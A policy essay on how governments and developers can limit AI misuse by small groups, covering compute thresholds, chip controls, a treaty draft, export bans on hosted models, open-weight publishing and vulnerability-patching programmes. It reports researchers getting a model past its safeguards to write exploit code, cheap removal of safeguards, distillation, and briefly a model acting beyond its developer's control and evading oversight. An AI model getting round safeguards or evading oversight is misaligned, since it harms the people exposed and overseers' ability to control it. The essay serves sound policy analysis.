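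Much of what happens after the main training run also falls outside the thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The run that turned Qwen into s1 used about 1/300,000 of the compute that trained Qwen.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe further gains that need no new training, such as giving a model better tools or more computing time per question. In one case, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by combining many attempts at each answer. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the research group GovAI, still want rules for models, but they also want rules for the companies, agents and cloud services that use them. They note that developers increasingly test what an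 actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. These tests come close to directly measuring the smallest group able to build a dangerous capability, though developers can't foresee every tool that outsiders will build.

### Chip controls and monitored data centres

Export controls on chips apply earlier, when a buyer tries to get the hardware. The supply chain depends on unusually few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them.

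The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it issued a rule on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

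These controls are designed to stop a foreign state or company that needs thousands of chips, and they do hinder developers at that scale. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. They conclude that hardware limits can slow a developer but can't prevent gains from better methods that work on any machine. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on weakened chips.

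Chip export controls have little direct effect on a small group. Five people in an unrestricted country can rent eight H100s for $24 an hour, and the order doesn't look unusual. The indirect effect may be larger, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. If a chip shortage slows those companies, small groups everywhere will wait longer for new models they can download for free, though how much longer is unknown. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should drop export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs.

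Tracking chips after the sale would close some of the gap. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments make inventories of existing chips and require new ones to report their location securely in order to work. It also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips. These buyers could still get computing through a provider, by renting it from large data centres.

Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. By their figures, 100 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four months. Developers can now train one model across machines in several places, which makes a large run harder to detect. But in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect the groups with the most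 chips to stay ahead.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards AI much smarter than humans. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers think such AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty has to cover small groups, though they are not its main target, because the smallest group able to build dangerous AI keeps getting smaller and one violation anywhere could defeat the treaty's purpose.

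| Activity | Limit | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium training runs | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only methods on an approved list |
| Large training runs | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
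| Further training of existing models | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | A ban |
| Clusters of chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | A move to declared, monitored sites within 120 days |

Together, the limits on chips and training would let a group with a legal, unmonitored cluster do small training runs easily but would make a banned run very slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models, and owners of larger clusters could still use their chips remotely.

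Better software would undo this arrangement. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of one after four years, which is roughly the power of a good gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable.

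Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to stop research that makes general AI more capable or weakens the means of checking compliance. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and watch for secret programmes. Safe work on narrow applications would continue.

The treaty relies on this restriction more than its text suggests. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in 4.2 years, and training it would no longer be subject to any oversight. If the compute falls 16-fold each year, the median that Scher himself estimated a month after the treaty appeared, this would happen in 20 months.

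Even under a perfect research ban, small groups could still train or modify some models. The run that produced s1 used roughly a thousandth of the compute that would require approval, and removing a model's safeguards can take similarly little. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already published. In 2025, they judged that models at the treaty's limit were not yet dangerous, but warned that delay would weaken the plan. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed a whole simulated network attack and GLM-5.3 has broken into recent versions of Firefox.

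### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. An American pause without China might gain only about six months. A joint halt would also require each country to let the other inspect its military data centres, or to prove in some other way that they contain no secret project. Scher and colleagues point to arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included hundreds of inspections despite deep distrust. But unlike missiles, model weights can be copied, and one hidden copy could be enough to break a ban.

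The treaty would have large downsides even if everyone complied. The world would give up the benefits of stronger AI for years or decades, and companies that have invested on the assumption of steady progress would lose a great deal. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. They justify these losses by comparing them with the chance of human extinction, which many experts put at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand would reasonably judge that the treaty gives up far too much.

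These rules could also endanger liberty, because officials would track researchers, decide which methods they may use and inspect private computers. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research and that narrow legal powers, shared between countries, would limit abuse. They add that an uncontrolled race could leave one to ten people in command of a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. Their reply is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. A government worried mainly about small groups of criminals would struggle to justify such powers.

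### Which losses governments could not undo

A government might reject the treaty now but want the option later. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, examines 15 ways governments could lose that option and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in algorithms; new methods that need far less computing; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
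| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads to many suppliers; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | People find ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lose credibility |

The nearly irreversible losses all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. A government can negotiate with a state that refuses inspectors, and it can in principle buy back or seize chips, but it can't make researchers forget a cheaper way to train a model.

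Creating a dangerous model is on the list even if nobody publishes the model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. During training, the developer stores many copies on different machines and cannot reliably prove to a rival that all of them are gone, so governments would have to watch the far larger number of machines able to run the model. This is also the main reason the treaty is designed to stop a model before training instead of controlling its use.

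The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they favour the kind of treaty that Barnett helped to write. The case for irreversibility is strong where it rests on copying, but weaker where it rests on progress in algorithms, because nobody knows how much cheaper training can get before improvements run out. Barnett admits that no one can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early for that reason. But this uncertainty also means that early action could impose burdens without any benefit.

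### Controlling who can use a model

A single customer can misuse a hosted model, so rules on access can apply even to someone acting alone. The provider can enforce them through the customer's account, which it can refuse, monitor or close.

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to people it trusts and widens access later. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got some blocked requests through would still not unlock the most dangerous abilities. This also blocks some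 legitimate requests from security staff.

Checks on customers are less developed. In 2024 the US government proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but it never took effect. Even a strict identity check would miss someone using stolen access codes, as the political hacker did.

The security of a model's weights matters because the owner can't control a stolen copy. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the owner capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the copying would take three months, giving the company far more time to notice. Such limits increase the size of the smallest group able to steal the weights, but they don't stop an insider from taking them out on a disk, or prevent distillation,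 which needs only the model's answers.

Companies have begun to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning. By then the US government had not put any of the accused Chinese companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Measures like Anthropic's probably work better against campaigns that need millions of answers than against a small team that needs a thousand.

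### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

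Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that if such a narrow finding were generally treated as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nearly all new releases would halt. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

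Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government did not publish its order or its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the order. The Commerce Department often uses that law to send companies private letters about particular foreign buyers of chips, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

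The ban ended in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for what Fortune (2026) reported was a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, 19 days after the shutdown.

In return, Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of misuse and staff for joint research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

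The directive showed that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model within hours. It also showed that this power is hard to target when the provider knows little about its customers. The rule was aimed at foreigners but also shut out Americans, including people who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

The ban could not remove similar capabilities from the market. Within days, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2. According to Lawfare, Z.ai advertised it as a model without borders that any business could run on its own machines. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain while customers could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic's new safeguards and promises probably also mattered, because they gave the government a reason to lift the ban without admitting a mistake.

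### Limits on publishing weights

Once a model's weights are public, every control described so far loses most of its effect on that model. A compute threshold no longer helps because the expensive training run is over. Users don't need an account that a provider could close. A group still needs chips to run the model, but it can use ones it already owns, and an ordinary business often uses more computing than a harmful campaign does. Governments also can't recall the copies that people have already made.

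*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than those on physical goods, and the encryption rules of the 1990s fit that pattern. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. For a published model, the remaining chokepoints are mostly chips and large data centres. Controls on these matter for the biggest models, which no home computer can hold, but matter very little for models that run on a gaming graphics card.

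The last effective moment to act is therefore before publication, but governments have mostly not acted by then. In January 2025 the US government announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it exempted open models and withdrew the whole rule that May. One reason for the exemption, according to an article in Just Security, was the fierce reaction to an earlier Californian bill that developers of open models had seen as a threat.

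In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to limit open-weight models, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions of its own. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews mean little unless a government can ban the models that fail them, including open-weight ones.

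The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked American lawmakers in December to preserve access to open models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Truth on the Market adds that defenders need open models too. Restrictions also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

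The practical objection, that a ban in one country stops only the developers who obey that country's laws, is harder to answer. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so if the United States acted alone, American researchers would lose the right to publish while criminals in the country could still download Chinese models such as GLM-5.3. Schiffer (2026) makes a similar point about trade policy in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, arguing that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

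A joint American and Chinese limit would delay small groups, and the earlier estimates give a rough idea of how long. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or $17 million of computing. With open releases, a group that has $17,000 can probably download a model that has it within a year. If nobody published such a model, the group would have to wait until training became a thousand times cheaper, which takes 2.6 years if software improves tenfold a year and 4.8 years if it improves threefold. The limit would therefore delay the group by roughly two to four years, or less if the group could steal the weights or distil the model from a hosted one. Any model already published would stay available.

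## Measures that still work once a capability has spread

A joint limit on publishing weights might delay a small group by two to four years, but the capability would still spread eventually. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. They can build defences during the *adaptation window*, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which is a rough guide to the window's current length.

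### Toner's case against lasting non-proliferation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner separates two things a government might try to control. A *frontier target* is whatever the most capable models can do at a given date. Training those models takes enormous clusters of chips, so officials can find the few developers involved. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of skill, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling, so officials would have to watch more people every year.

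Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs a lot of scarce material. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed kept shrinking. Inspectors would have started by watching enrichment plants and ended up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would similarly become more intrusive and less effective.

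Toner therefore wants governments to treat the end of this window, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", as a deadline. Before then, they could help power and water companies rework their security, build the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as examples.

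Developers can lengthen the window by delaying open releases. Better forecasts also help, because people don't prepare for a capability they don't expect. When OpenAI reported that Deep Research was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, Toner concluded that the window for that capability had already opened.

Toner's disagreement with supporters of non-proliferation is narrower than the title suggests. Toner favours holding back open releases for a year or two, and finds that many people who call for non-proliferation want little more than that. Toner disagrees mainly with those who want to contain a capability indefinitely.

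### Four months to repair the software

The best-documented attempt to use an adaptation window is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. On 14 August, 129 days after Glasswing began, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with some of the same abilities.

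Suppose Mythos Preview finds a serious flaw in a free, open-source program on 1 May. An expert takes two weeks to confirm it. The program's maintainers, often volunteers, then take two weeks to write a patch, the average Anthropic gives for serious flaws, and release it on 29 May. By convention, the finder waits about 45 more days, until 13 July, before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. That is a month before GLM-5.3 comes out. But if the maintainers need three months, the patch comes out at about the same time as GLM-5.3, and users are exposed until they install it.

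The two-week average repair time was probably too low because it left out all the slow repairs. When Anthropic published it, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The table covers open-source flaws of every severity. Most of the May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the later ones come from Anthropic (2026).

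| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports if Anthropic sent no more. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws were still unpatched in November, well after GLM-5.3 came out.

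These figures somewhat overstate the backlog, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and some reports are duplicates or mistakes. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations. Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry's work on Firefox showed that AI can turn public fixes into working attacks.

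Finding software flaws is no longer the main difficulty. Anthropic says that human review limits how many it can report, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, was left with one minor flaw from five "confirmed" Mythos findings after hours of checking. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

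VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also counted only 217 fixes. KIberblick traced the difference to VulnCheck's use of a narrower category in Anthropic's records. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says that 80% are now fixed. The sample is small and self-reported, but it suggests that maintainers can fix a far larger share of the flaws reported to them if someone else checks the findings first.

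Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers can. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on a weaker model, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Four months is therefore enough time for a well-staffed company to fix many flaws, but not for volunteers who maintain widely used software.

### Acting after the capability has spread

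Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, break the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Rules on training and access, including compute thresholds, act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the rest:

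- *Avoidance* makes dangerous use harder or more likely to be punished.
- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

For an attack on a hospital's network, the threat of prosecution is a form of avoidance, up-to-date software is a defence, and backup power is a remedy. The earlier formula gives the number of successful attacks as *N* × *q* × *s*, where *N* is the number of groups able to attack, *q* is the share of those groups that try, and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. Avoidance lowers *q*, defence lowers *s*, and a remedy lowers the harm from each success. Halving *q*, *s* and the harm from each success would offset an eightfold rise in *N*. Bernardi and colleagues define *resilience* as a society's capacity to keep adapting in this way, by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether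 they worked.

Giving defenders early access to a capability is a defence best suited to hacking, because the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company combined its programmes for defenders into three levels of access. By then the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

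It is much less clear how many attacks this prevented. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The repairs may have come in time, or few attackers may have wanted to use those flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check its results.

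Making biological or chemical weapons takes materials and equipment, even with help from an AI model, so controls on the physical steps still apply. DNA order screening is the most developed example, though one careless supplier can defeat it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the practical work remained difficult even with the chatbots of that time, which gives this approach some support.

Payment checks do a similar job against crimes committed for money. At one bank taking part in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The criminal had already deceived people but still needed the bank to send the money. This is a single case, reported by the company that sells the model. Payment checks also do nothing against an attacker who wants to cause damage rather than make money.

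Stronger baseline security protects against ordinary break-ins, whether or not the attacker uses AI. It includes a second login check, prompt software updates, safer default settings and good records of network activity. The best evidence is the firewall campaign that Amazon uncovered, in which updated software and closed entry points repeatedly stopped the attacker. These precautions offer less protection against a new, unpatched flaw, although they can limit how far an intruder gets.

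Incident reporting can cover any kind of harm, including kinds nobody predicted, but only after the first victims have suffered it. Amazon's published account, for example, let other firewall owners learn which weaknesses to fix. In Britain, a team at AISI monitors how organisations use frontier models and advises the government on the risks. Reporting works poorly when victims don't notice an attack or prefer to hide it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in an incident can also be hard to establish.

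Liability makes a company pay for harm that its carelessness allowed. It could apply to a software maker that ignores reported flaws or a DNA supplier that skips its checks, however small the attacking group is. It has little effect on an attacker with no assets, and applying it to volunteers who maintain software might lead them to stop. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes to spread the cost of cyberattacks, but they offer these as illustrations of their framework and make no claim about how well such schemes work.

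Policing works against attackers whom the authorities can find and who want to avoid punishment. It can target people who commit harmful acts rather than everyone who knows how. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have criminalized posting any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Such a law can still be enforced when millions of people can read the instructions.

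Policing becomes harder when an attacker no longer needs accomplices, and it offers little protection against someone who is abroad or willing to die. The lack of a deliberate epidemic so far is only weak evidence that fear of punishment deters attackers, since most people able to start one probably don't want to.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and strong models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work in those conditions. They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society.

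Kapoor and Narayanan argue more fully against non-proliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it. A country that had neglected its other defences would then be worse off than if it had never relied on the chokepoint. To keep the policy working, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license access to hosted ones. It would also face demands for similar powers over the next powerful technology.

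They point to the internet's early years, when self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and paying outsiders to report flaws, while governments didn't restrict access to computers. Some of the automatic testing tools, which anyone could download, found flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools still helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

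This is encouraging, but those tools only found flaws. AI agents can also write and carry out attacks, as they did in RAND's retest of its hacking challenges. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and note that attackers don't have to go through the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects. A hospital usually does, so the slow pace of institutions, which is the main reason to expect gradual economic change, puts defenders at a disadvantage.

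Money is also a problem, because the organisations most at risk include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have far less to spend on security than the companies that first joined Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, none of which the US government has managed well. Bernardi and colleagues compare AI with climate policy, where about 27% of spending is on adapting to climate change. RAND suggests civil defence and the post-2001 preparations for terrorist attacks as models for local governments and companies.

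As a partial answer, Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers can use their stronger models to protect others. A developer could scan a hospital's software for free, using a better model than any attacker has. Glasswing shows that this works for finding flaws. The approach helps with repairs only if models also write reliable patches and someone has time to check and install them, so paying for that work may now do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

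The developers' lead may also be smaller than the published lag suggests, because an attacker can spend more on running a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker who needs only one success can easily pay for the extra tokens.

### Attacks that need to succeed only once

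Defences that stop 99% of attempts would greatly reduce fraud, but they might not be enough against a pathogen that could kill millions from a single release. If a hundred groups tried independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Giving defenders a stronger model may not help much either, because they may be unable to develop and distribute a treatment in time.

Supporters of resilience reply that a biological attack has many steps and that governments can make several of them harder now. Disease monitoring, protective equipment and faster vaccine production would also reduce deaths from natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. These are good reasons to start on such measures, but the measures don't make it safe to let the capability spread. Heim and Pilz want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and to act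 early to delay them, if necessary by tightening control over computing power. A delay of two to four years helps more against biological attacks than against hacking, where defenders can make many repairs within months.

### When there may be no window

A model that automates AI research could shorten the time before each later capability spreads. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a capability tenfold each year, a thousandfold reduction takes three years. If AI made that progress ten times faster, the same reduction would take less than four months, roughly the time between Glasswing's launch and GLM-5.3.

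Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. But cheaper training may not require open-ended research. A change that lets a model reach the same score with less computing is easy to check, and Karpathy's agents have already found several such changes to nanochat.

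A model that acts beyond its developer's control is a different problem, because it could do harm before anyone else has a copy. Giving defenders early access might increase the danger, since they would be running the system they needed protection from. Bernardi and colleagues suggest human approval for high-stakes decisions, strict audits and whistleblower protections. Those measures could stop people from gradually handing too much authority to AI, but would be weak against a model that could evade them.

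Toner says the argument for adaptation windows doesn't cover an AI takeover. Toner is also pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, but is more open to controls on chips for dangers that first appear at the frontier. A government can't stop someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement, but it has a realistic chance of limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips.
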